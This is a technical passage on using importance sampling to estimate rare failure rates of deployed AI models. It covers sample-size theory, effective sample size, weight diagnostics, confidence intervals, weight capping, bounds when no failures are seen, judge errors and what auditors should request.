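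The theorem's formal guarantee requires far more samples, which Owen calculates as 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(KL) for 95% confidence. Even then, the guarantee allows an error of about 0.05√μ, which is five times the failure rate when μ is 1 in 10,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis wanted upper and lower limits of the same order and did not try to optimise the constants.

### An estimate of exactly 1

The self-normalised estimate can fail in a more misleading way when the sample is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this with a specially chosen definition of failure:

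1. Let n = exp(KL − t) and a = exp(KL − t/2).
2. Call an output a failure if its weight is at most a. The true failure rate is P_p(w ≤ a).
3. Weights average 1 under the proposal, so a single weight exceeds a with probability at most 1/a.
4. The chance that any of the n weights exceeds a is therefore at most n/a = exp(−t/2).
5. If none does, every sample is a failure and the estimate is 1.

For 1,000 responses of 400 tokens and a divergence of 20 nats, t is 13.1 and a is about 700,000. In more than 99.8% of such samples the estimate is exactly 1, while the true failure rate under the lognormal model is 15%.

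The reverse case is more worrying for a safety evaluation. If the same outputs count as successes, the estimate is almost always zero, although the true failure rate is 85%. This example defines failure by weight, which no real judge does, but the result would be similar if the new model failed mainly on responses that the old model almost never gave.

### The sample size for rare failures

When failures are rare, an evaluator cares about the error relative to μ. For the plain estimate, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the deployment distribution with the distribution of failures in deployment. The required sample size becomes the exponential of that distribution's divergence from the proposal, which works out to

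(geometric mean weight of failures in deployment)/μ.

The formula gives 1/μ samples under direct sampling, where every weight is 1, and one sample under the ideal proposal, where every failure has weight μ.

The condition about log-weights matters here too. In the earlier example of outright harmful answers and harmful stories, the uneven proposal gave outright answers a weight of 0.00002 and stories a weight of 1. Stories made up 90% of failures, so the geometric mean weight is about 0.34 and the formula gives 3,400 samples. But a story appears only about once in 11,000 samples, so a set of 3,400 has a 74% chance of containing none. The formula gives too few samples because the log-weights take two values that are far apart, and drawing one kind of failure doesn't make up for missing the other.

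One of the paper's examples contains a sign error. The example estimates the probability of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, using a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal. The paper gives a required sample size of about 10²⁸, but the exact calculation gives about 5, compared with 6.5 × 10¹⁶ for direct sampling.

Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, apply the same theory to physical systems disturbed by random noise. They study a standard method that moves the proposal to the most likely way for the event to happen. They find that the required sample size grows like 1/√ε as the noise level ε falls, whether calculated from the KL divergence or the variance. In one of their examples, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 lowers the event's probability from about 1 in 800 to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, but at this rate the required sample size would grow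 only about tenfold. They assume that a single most likely route dominates all the others, and acknowledge that this is hard to verify when there are many variables. A language model with several unrelated kinds of failure may well violate this assumption.

### A sample size from the second moment

The older theory uses κ = E_q[w²], the second moment of the weights, which is also the average weight in deployment. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove the limit of 12κ/n on the bias mentioned earlier. They also show that, for any f between −1 and 1, the self-normalised estimate has

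mean squared error ≤ 4κ/n.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) bounds the bias more tightly, by 4κ/n. An evaluator can also tighten the bound on the mean squared error by applying it to 2f − 1, which is 1 for a failure and −1 for a success. The error in the estimated average of 2f − 1 is twice the error in the estimated failure rate, so the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate is at most κ/n.

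A typical error of one percentage point therefore takes at most 10,000κ samples. The bound is of little use for rare failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound for a relative error of 10% is 10 billion times κ samples, while direct sampling needs only a million. The bound holds for every possible f, so it doesn't get smaller when failures are rare.

The two theories give different sample sizes because κ is the arithmetic mean of the weights in deployment and exp(KL) is their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller, and a few very large weights can make it much larger. Under the lognormal model, κ = exp(2KL), so when KL is 10 nats, κ is about 485 million and exp(KL) is about 22,000.

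They also have different standards for success. A few very bad samples can make the mean squared error large, even if most samples give good estimates. Chatterjee and Diaconis require only that the error is small with high probability, and they argue that a sample size based on the variance is often far larger than necessary. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, recommends using the second moment when it is finite and the KL divergence when it is not.

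Whether an evaluator can safely use fewer than κ samples depends on the failure rate. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that if n is far below κ, some definition of failure almost always produces an error about as large as the share of deployed outputs with weights above κ. At 10 nats under the lognormal model, that share is 1.3%. Missing those outputs would hardly affect an estimate of average quality, but they could include every failure of a model that fails 1% of the time.

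Owen's software project allows an exact comparison, because its ten steps have independent, exponentially distributed lengths. If the proposal multiplies a step's average length by four, a step that takes T times its original average gets a weight of 4 exp(−0.75T). Each step stretched this way adds log 4 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats to the divergence and multiplies κ by 16/7.

| Steps stretched | exp(KL) | κ | Samples | n/κ | Observed effective size |
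|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 580 | 3,900 | 10,000 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Four on the critical path | 13 | 27 | 200,000 | 7,300 | 7,470 |

The first proposal used 17 times as many samples as exp(KL), yet one of them carried 43% of the total weight. κ was a better guide than exp(KL) here. With the second proposal, the observed effective sample size was close to n/κ, as expected in a large sample. With the first, it was almost twice n/κ, probably because the samples missed some of the heaviest weights.

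### Deriving the effective sample size

The effective sample size is meant to be the number of deployment samples that would give the same variance as the weighted estimate. Owen's short derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers and the outcomes Y as independent with a common variance σ²:

Var(ΣwY/Σw) = σ² Σw²/(Σw)² = σ²/(effective sample size).

The weight and the outcome both depend on the same output, so they are often related. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) works through a fuller derivation. The derivation starts from the ratio of the two variances, ignores the bias, and approximates the variance of the self-normalised estimate with a Taylor expansion. It then drops a remainder equal to E_p[(w − κ)(f − μ)²], which leaves n/κ, and estimates κ from the sample.

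For a failure indicator, there is no need to drop the remainder. With w_F and w_S again standing for the average weights of failures and successes in deployment, the large-sample results are

true effective size = n/[(1 − μ)w_F + μw_S],

value from the usual formula = n/[μw_F + (1 − μ)w_S].

The formula multiplies the weights by the wrong shares, so when failures are rare it depends almost entirely on the weights of successes, while the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the weights of failures. In the earlier two-type population, where w_F is 0.2 and w_S is 1.8, 100 samples give as precise an estimate as about 278 deployment samples, but the formula gives 61.

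The formula always gives a value between 1 and n, so it can't show that a proposal is better than direct sampling or, as Elvira and colleagues point out, that the variance is infinite.

A more useful figure is the effective size among failures alone, n_F = (Σwf)²/Σw²f. If n_S is the same quantity for successes and μ̂ is the self-normalised estimate, the usual estimates of relative standard error are

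plain: √(1/n_F − 1/n),

self-normalised: (1 − μ̂)√(1/n_F + 1/n_S).

In Owen's second run, a relative standard error of about 1.1% implies that n_F was about 7,600. This measures something different from the overall figure of 7,470, and the two are close only by coincidence. Direct sampling would have needed about 240 million simulated projects to produce 7,600 overruns.

### Weights that check themselves

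Both effective sizes come from the same weights they are supposed to check. If the sample lacks the largest weights, the estimate of κ is too low and the effective size is too high.

This can happen even in very large samples. Sanz-Alonso compares the two theories using a standard bell curve as the proposal and the same curve shifted by 3.5 standard deviations as the target. The KL divergence gives a necessary sample size of 217, and the second moment gives about 10,000. Sanz-Alonso estimated the second moment from 100 million random draws. Its exact value is exp(3.5²), which raises the 10,000 to about 170,000. Most of the second moment comes from draws around seven standard deviations from the proposal's centre, and a sample of 100 million almost never includes one.

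Estimated standard errors have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance of the plain estimate will probably be below that tolerance, however different p and q are. Their upper bound on that sample size is impractically large, about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, and they have no corresponding proof for self-normalised estimates. In a more practical example, they reweight tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If each run consists of 1,000 sets of 100 tosses, about four runs in ten contain no set with more than 65 heads. In those runs, the average weight is typically about 0.16 instead of its expected value of 1, but its estimated standard error is only about 0.06. The effective sample size is about 7, which is still far too high but low enough to serve as a warning.

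Altering the weights can remove even this warning. Elvira and colleagues note that resampling in proportion to the weights returns the effective size to n, even if every new sample is a copy of the same output. Landesberg and Narayan's stabilised weights similarly raised the effective size without improving the ranking. Evaluators should therefore calculate every check from the raw weights.

### A kind of failure the proposal never reaches

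Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each occurring in 5 of every 100,000 outputs, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The proposal produces the first kind half of the time, never produces the second, and otherwise gives successes in their usual proportions. Failures then have a weight of 0.0001 and successes a weight of almost 2. A typical sample of 1,000 gives:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
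| Estimated failure rate | 5 in 100,000 |
| Relative standard error (plain) | 3.2% |
| Average weight | 1.00, with a standard error of 0.03 |
| Largest share of the total weight | 0.2% |
| Effective sample size | 500 |
| Effective size among failures | 500 |

The estimate is half the true rate, yet nothing in the table shows that it is wrong. The average weight converges to 0.99995 instead of 1 because the second kind of failure never appears in the samples. But it would take about 1.6 billion samples for that gap to reach two standard errors.

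The result is usually the same if the proposal leaves the second kind of failure as rare as it is in deployment, like the stories in the earlier example. If one such failure does appear, its weight of 1 reduces the effective size among failures from 500 to 1.1, while the overall effective size barely changes.

### The checks in order

The quickest check is to compute the average weight, which should be close to 1 if the weights are exact. An average far below 1 suggests that the sample has missed a large part of deployment. An average far above 1 may come from one draw with a very large weight or from errors in the probabilities, such as a wrong temperature setting. The check can't detect a missing region that is smaller than the noise in the average. Like control variates, the check doesn't help when the weights contain an unknown constant or come from category shares.

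The next check is the largest weight's share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging this share over repeated samples of the same size and accepting that size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. If the share in one sample is Q, the effective sample size is between 1/Q and 1/Q². In Owen's first run, the share was 43%, so the effective sample size could not exceed 5.4, whatever the other 9,999 weights were.

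A small share can still be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the proposal picks uniformly from N items, but one item makes up slightly more than half of the target. Until the sample includes that item, all the weights are equal and the largest share is 1/n. With exact weights, the first check would catch this, because the average weight would be about 0.5.

The evaluator should then calculate the effective size among failures and the largest share of the failures' weight. These show whether the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted failures, which the overall figures can hide. In the example above, a single failure of the second kind would hold 0.1% of the total weight but 95% of the failures' weight. For a self-normalised estimate, the effective size among successes also matters. A kind of failure that isn't in the sample won't show up in any of these figures.

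It also helps to recalculate the effective size on a quarter and then half of the data, since it should grow roughly in proportion to n. Agapiou and colleagues describe how this proportional growth fails when the weights have infinite variance. For example, if the chance of a weight above x falls like x^(−1.5), the effective size grows only like n^(2/3), so 100 times as many samples give about 22 times the effective size.

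A more formal check looks at how quickly the largest weights thin out. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. They use the top 20% of the weights or the top 3√n, whichever is fewer. The fitted shape, k̂, estimates how heavy the tail is. The variance is finite if the true k is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the error of a raw average shrinks like n^(k−1), so halving it takes about ten times as many samples at k = 0.7 and about 1,000 times as many at k = 0.9. They advise distrusting the estimate if

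k̂ > min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

This threshold is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,000.

In the earlier example where conversation lengths are exponentially distributed and the weights correct for length alone, k equals 1 minus the ratio of the average test length to the average deployed length. It is 0.5 when test conversations average half the deployed length and 0.7 when they average 30% of it. The check is also useful when the weights have an upper limit that is too high to noticeably affect the sample.

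Vehtari and colleagues also use the fitted curve to replace the largest weights with smoother values. In a simulation with exponential distributions like these, this always gave a lower error than the raw weights. The *pareto diagnostics* guide for the statistical software Stan documents functions that calculate k̂, its threshold and the minimum sample size.

For a failure rate, the evaluator should also fit the tail of w times f, since failures can have a heavier tail than the weights as a whole. This fit needs many failures. With 1,000 samples it uses the 94 largest values, and most of those are zero if there are only 30 failures. The fitted curve also only extrapolates from the weights in the sample, so it can't reveal a separate group of much larger weights that the sample missed. In the example with two kinds of failure, the largest weights are all equal, so there is no tail to fit.

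The last check is to estimate the rate again with new samples from a different proposal, preferably one built from different examples of failure or trained on a different signal. If the two estimates differ by much more than their combined standard error, at least one proposal is missing something. But the estimates can agree and both be wrong. In the example, a second proposal that finds only the second kind of failure would also give 5 in 100,000, half the true rate.

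Evaluators can avoid this mistake by calculating the weight each proposal would give the other's failures. The first proposal gives its own failures a weight of 0.0001, but it would give the second proposal's failures an infinite weight if it could never produce them, or a weight of 1 if it produced them as rarely as deployment does. Either weight would show, without any new judgements, that the first proposal undersamples those failures. Pooling the two samples, with the mixture of both proposals in the denominator of the weights, would then give the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

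Failures that have already occurred in deployment can serve the same purpose. If the proposal misses half of all deployment failures, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one that it misses. Incidents reported by users are a weaker test, because users are more likely to report some kinds of failure than others.

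## Putting an interval on the estimate and reporting few or no failures

A 95% interval is a range computed so that, over many repeated evaluations, it would contain the true failure rate 95% of the time. The usual interval for a self-normalised estimate is easy to compute, but the possible error is estimated only from the outputs in the sample, so the interval is unreliable when the sample contains few failures and useless when it contains none.

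### The usual standard error

Replacing μ with the estimate μ̂ in the large-sample variance derived earlier gives

standard error = √(Σ w²(f − μ̂)²) / Σ w.

Any unknown constant in the weights cancels. Suppose an evaluator has 20 judged outputs:

| Outputs | Weight of each | Failure? | Σ w | Σ w f | Σ w²(f − μ̂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | No | 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2 | No | 10 | 0 | 1.25 |
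| 4 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5.06 |
| Total: 20 | | | 20 | 5 | 7.03 |

The estimate is 5/20, or 25%, and the standard error is √7.03/20, or 13.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1% to 51%.

The negative lower limit is an obvious fault. A less obvious one is that a single output supplies 72% of the last column's sum, so the standard error depends mostly on that output. Hesterberg recommends checking that a few terms don't dominate this sum, and warns that the standard error can be untrustworthy even in large samples because the weights are often highly skewed.

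### Why the interval is too narrow

The estimate is a ratio, and its distribution in small samples is lopsided. In the earlier population with two types of output, where the true failure rate is 10%, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate in only 78% of samples of five. With samples of ten the figure rises to 94%, but nearly all of the intervals that miss are too low. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 5.5% of samples, instead of the intended 2.5%, and above it in only 0.1%. This happens because a sample with few failures gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is shortest when the estimate is too low.

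A larger sample cures this problem but may still lack the largest weights. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, and the proposal makes one of them much rarer than it is in deployment:

| Output | Share of deployment | Share of samples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampled failure | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Undersampled failure | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Success | 98% | 89.9% | 1.09 |

The true failure rate is 2%. About 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no undersampled failure, and the roughly 100 failures they do contain give a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. When one undersampled failure appears, the estimate rises to about 2% and the standard error becomes ten times as large. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

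Combining several runs can make this worse. Statisticians often weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, but Owen warns against using estimated variances for this, because they tend to be correlated with the estimates. If one run misses the heavy failures and gives 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, and another gives 2% with a standard error of 1 point, inverse-variance weighting puts 99% of the weight on the first run and gives 1.01%. For a proposal that improves from round to round, Owen suggests weighting round k by √k. If the variance in round k is proportional to k^(−y), with y between 0 and 1, the variance of the combined estimate is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible.

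### Jackknife, bootstrap and log odds

The jackknife recomputes the estimate with each output left out in turn and derives a standard error from the spread of the results. In the table of 20 outputs, leaving out the heaviest failure lowers the estimate from 25% to 12%, while leaving out any other output changes it by less than three points. The jackknife standard error is 14.9 points, compared with the usual 13.3, and the bias-corrected estimate is 25.6%. The jackknife assumes that the estimate responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and its interval is still symmetric.

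The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and uses the range of the middle 95% of their estimates as the interval. This interval can be lopsided and never extends below zero. The method assumes that the sample resembles the population, including in its largest weights. In the example, the heaviest failure is missing from 36% of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26%, so the interval mainly reflects how often that one output was drawn.

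Both methods can handle repeated responses to the same prompt, which are not independent, if the evaluator resamples or leaves out whole prompts rather than single responses. Suppose an evaluator draws ten responses to each of 100 equally weighted prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The 1,000 responses then hold no more information than 100, one per prompt, and a standard error that treats them as independent is too small by a factor of about 3.2.

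A third method builds the interval on the log odds, log(μ̂/(1 − μ̂)), and converts the limits back. The standard error on this scale is

√(1/n_F + 1/n_S),

where n_F and n_S are the effective sample sizes among failures and successes. In the table these are 2.5 and 10, so the standard error is 0.71. The interval multiplies and divides the estimated odds of 1 to 3 by exp(1.96 × 0.71), or about 4, which gives 7.7% to 57%. The method assumes that the log odds are roughly bell-shaped. This works well in the two-type population, where with ten samples the interval misses on each side 1.1% of the time, counting samples with no failures or no successes as misses.

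The log-odds interval is a sensible default when the sample contains dozens of failures and no single weight dominates. But none of these methods would help with the undersampled failure, because they all assume that the weights outside the sample resemble those in it.

### Finite-sample bounds

A finite-sample bound holds at the actual sample size instead of only in the limit. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive one for logged decisions. If the outcome of interest is success, and ŝ is the self-normalised success rate, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2,

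true success rate ≥ B(ŝ − ε) − √(x/(2n)).

Here ε allows for noise in the weighted average, B is a factor of at most 1 that allows for bias, and the last term allows for the random choice of prompts. The bound is zero if either difference is negative. The evaluator finds ε and B by repeatedly drawing new responses to the same prompts from the proposal and computing their weights. These responses don't need judging, but computing their weights requires knowing the proposal's probabilities exactly.

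A lower bound on success is an upper bound on failure, which is what a safety evaluation needs. But the proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one successful response. This suits classification, where one label is correct, but not a chatbot that could answer acceptably in many ways. The last term is also too large when failures are rare. At 95% confidence x is 3.7, so with 3,000 samples the term alone is 2.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million samples.

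Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated problem with 10,000 samples and an effective sample size of 655. In 100 repetitions, their bound and three other finite-sample bounds were always below the true value, so all four were more cautious than they needed to be. Theirs was the tightest at high confidence levels. An interval based on empirical likelihood, which is justified only in large samples, came much closer to the true value on average but missed it too often at high confidence. A simpler bound from Chebyshev's inequality was too weak to use on seven of eight real data sets.

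Later results cover more situations but are harder to turn into an interval. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives bounds that apply even if κ, the average squared weight, is infinite. *Generalizing self-normalized importance sampling with couplings* treats separately the case where the denominator falls below half its expected value. The probability of that case shrinks exponentially with the sample size.

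*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) covers proposals fitted to earlier samples. Its bounds separate the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n, from the effect of a poorly fitted proposal. They apply when the evaluator fixes the proposal before drawing the final samples. All of these bounds depend on how far the proposal is from the target, so an evaluator would have to know that distance or limit it by design.

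### Capping large weights

Evaluators often cap the weights, replacing w with the smaller of w and some limit M. This makes the estimate less variable, but it biases a plain estimate of a failure rate downwards because each product of w and f either stays the same or shrinks. In the population with an undersampled failure, a cap of 5 halves that failure's contribution, so the plain estimate averages 1.5% instead of 2%.

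The cap may still be worthwhile. With 1,000 samples, it reduces the root mean squared error from 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 samples, it raises the error from 0.3 to 0.5 points, because the bias stays the same while the noise shrinks. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) therefore recommends raising the cap as the sample grows. It also shows that capping helps most when the evaluator wants high confidence. If κ is finite, the paper's bound for uncapped weights needs 50 times as many samples at 99.9% confidence as at 95%. With a suitable cap, the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error probability shrinks.

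*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows how to include the bias in the interval. For a failure indicator,

capped rate ≤ μ ≤ capped rate + (1 − average capped weight).

In the example, the average capped weight is 0.995, so the true rate lies between 1.5% and 2.0%. These bounds depend on expected values, so the interval must also allow for the noise in estimating them. With 1,000 samples, the average capped weight has a standard error of about one percentage point, twice the 0.5-point gap between the bounds. But computing this average doesn't require judging any outputs, so an evaluator could compute it from 100,000 outputs and judge only 1,000. The method requires exact weights, because otherwise the average would include the unknown constant.

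Capping can push a self-normalised estimate up or down because it also reduces the denominator. The estimate falls if failures lose a larger share of their weight than successes do, as in the example. Suppose instead that the failures all have small weights, while successes that make up 40% of deployment have a weight of 10. A cap of 5 then removes a fifth of the total weight, so a true rate of 2% is estimated as 2.5%.

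Kuzborskij and colleagues also tested a smoother version, which divides p by q + λ instead of by q, with λ = 1/√n. This would not work for whole responses from a language model, because even the most likely long response usually has a probability far below any such λ, so every weight would be practically zero.

### No failures in the sample

If an evaluator samples n = 3,000 outputs directly from deployment and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate μ is the rate at which a sample of that size would contain no failures 5% of the time. Solving (1 − μ)^3000 = 0.05 gives μ ≈ 0.1%, or about 3/n.

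With a different proposal, the same calculation bounds only the failure rate under that proposal. Suppose the evaluator uses a defensive mixture that draws a tenth of the sample from deployment, so the exact weights can't exceed 10. The failure rate under the proposal is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the rate in deployment is at most ten times that, or 1%. The 300 outputs drawn from deployment would give the same bound on their own. The other 2,700 don't tighten it, because the model might fail only in ways that the rest of the proposal never produces.

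If W is the largest weight that any failure could have, the bound is about 3W/n:

| Sampling method | W | Upper bound from 0 failures in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1 | 0.1% |
| One-tenth of samples from deployment | 10 | 1% |
| Every kind of failure at least 100 times as common as in deployment | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| No limit on the weights | None | None |

The third row is what an evaluator hopes for from a proposal designed to produce failures, but it depends on an assumption about unobserved failures that the sample can't confirm.

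The self-normalised estimate is zero in every row, and so are its standard error and every bootstrap and jackknife estimate. The log odds are undefined. A report of "0%, standard error 0%" would be the same whether the guaranteed bound was 0.1% or 1%.

An evaluator who caps the weights at 10 after sampling has to raise the 1% bound by the average weight that the cap removed, because the true weight of a missed failure could be much higher than 10. If the capped weights average 0.97, this adds 3 percentage points and the bound becomes 4%, before allowing for noise in that average.

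Sometimes a tighter bound is possible. Failures make up at most 0.1% of the proposal, so in the worst case they are the 0.1% of outputs with the largest weights. If those weights average 4, the bound is 0.4%, compared with 1% using the maximum weight of 10. An evaluator can estimate this average from a large sample of outputs without judging whether each one is a failure.

A few failures with small weights leave the upper limit close to what it would be with no failures. Health statisticians face a similar problem when they calculate death rates that weight age groups differently. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* describes the Fay–Feuer interval, whose upper limit adds one imaginary death in the group with the largest weight and then uses a gamma distribution. With no failures, this limit is the same 3W/n. Suppose 3,000 outputs contain three failures,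 each with a weight of 0.1, and the largest possible weight is 10. The plain estimate is 0.01% and the usual upper limit is about 0.02%, but the Fay–Feuer limit is about 1%. The interval is approximate, and W must be the largest weight a failure could have, not the largest one observed.

### Errors in the weights and in the judge

All of these intervals assume that the weights and the judge's verdicts are correct. If estimated weights can be up to 20% too high or too low, then in the worst case for a self-normalised estimate, failures get 1.2 times their true weight and successes get 0.8 times theirs. The estimated odds of failure are then 1.5 times their true value, and more samples would not correct the error. An evaluator who estimates density ratios from data can refit them in every bootstrap resample. The interval then includes the sampling noise in the ratios, but not the bias from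 omitted features.

Judge errors can be far larger than the failure rate itself. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. The share of outputs flagged is

0.01% + 99.99% × 0.1% ≈ 0.11%,

which is 11 times the true rate. In a million outputs drawn directly from deployment, the judge would flag about 100 real failures and 1,000 harmless outputs. The usual 95% interval would be about 0.103% to 0.117%, which is narrow and completely wrong. Missed failures matter much less here. A judge that missed a fifth of them but raised no false alarms would give 0.008%.

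Importance sampling doesn't remove this bias and can hide it. For example, a proposal might produce failures half the time, with a weight of 0.0002 for each failure and about 2 for each success. In 61% of samples of 1,000, the judge raises no false alarms and the estimate is about 0.01%. A single false alarm increases the estimate to 0.21%, because that output has 20 times the weight of all 500 real failures combined.

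In principle, an evaluator can correct for a known false-positive rate:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate)/(share of failures caught − false-positive rate).

However, the false-positive rate must be known very precisely. Measuring it on 10,000 harmless outputs would give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, three times the failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 points would take about 10 million harmless outputs.

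Having people review every flagged output, or at least every one with a large weight, takes much less work. In the direct sample, 1,100 reviews would remove the false alarms, as long as the reviewers are reliable. Failures that the judge missed are harder to rule out. Reviewing 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and finding no failures would show only that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures, and that limit is ten times the true failure rate.

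### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor needs enough information to recompute the estimate and to judge what the interval leaves out:

- the target, including the model version, sampling settings, type and period of traffic, and whether the rate is per response or per conversation
- the proposal, and whether the evaluator fixed it before drawing the final samples
- how the evaluator computed the weights, whether they are exact, known up to a constant or estimated from data, and any cap
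- the raw numbers of failures and successes, the number of distinct prompts, and how many of the failures people confirmed
- the judge's false-positive and miss rates, with the number of outputs used to measure them
- the weight diagnostics, calculated before any capping, including the effective size among failures and the largest share of the standard-error sum that comes from one output
- the interval method and, if there are few or no failures, the largest weight that a failure could have and the reason for believing it
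- any choice made after seeing the results, such as the cap, the judge's cut-off, the definition of failure, the estimator or when to stop sampling

The last item matters because each choice gives the evaluator a chance to pick a lower estimate. In the population with an undersampled failure, an evaluator who drew two such failures would estimate a failure rate of about 3%. Capping the weights at 1 afterwards would reduce the estimate to about 1.3%, and a reader who saw only the capped result would have no reason to doubt it.

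If the evaluator tried several versions, the auditor should ask for all of them. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of versions. Kuzborskij and colleagues do this when choosing among three policies. With ten versions, each upper bound must hold with 99.5% confidence for the lowest to hold with 95% confidence. With no failures in 3,000 direct samples, moving from 95% to 99.5% confidence raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.18%.
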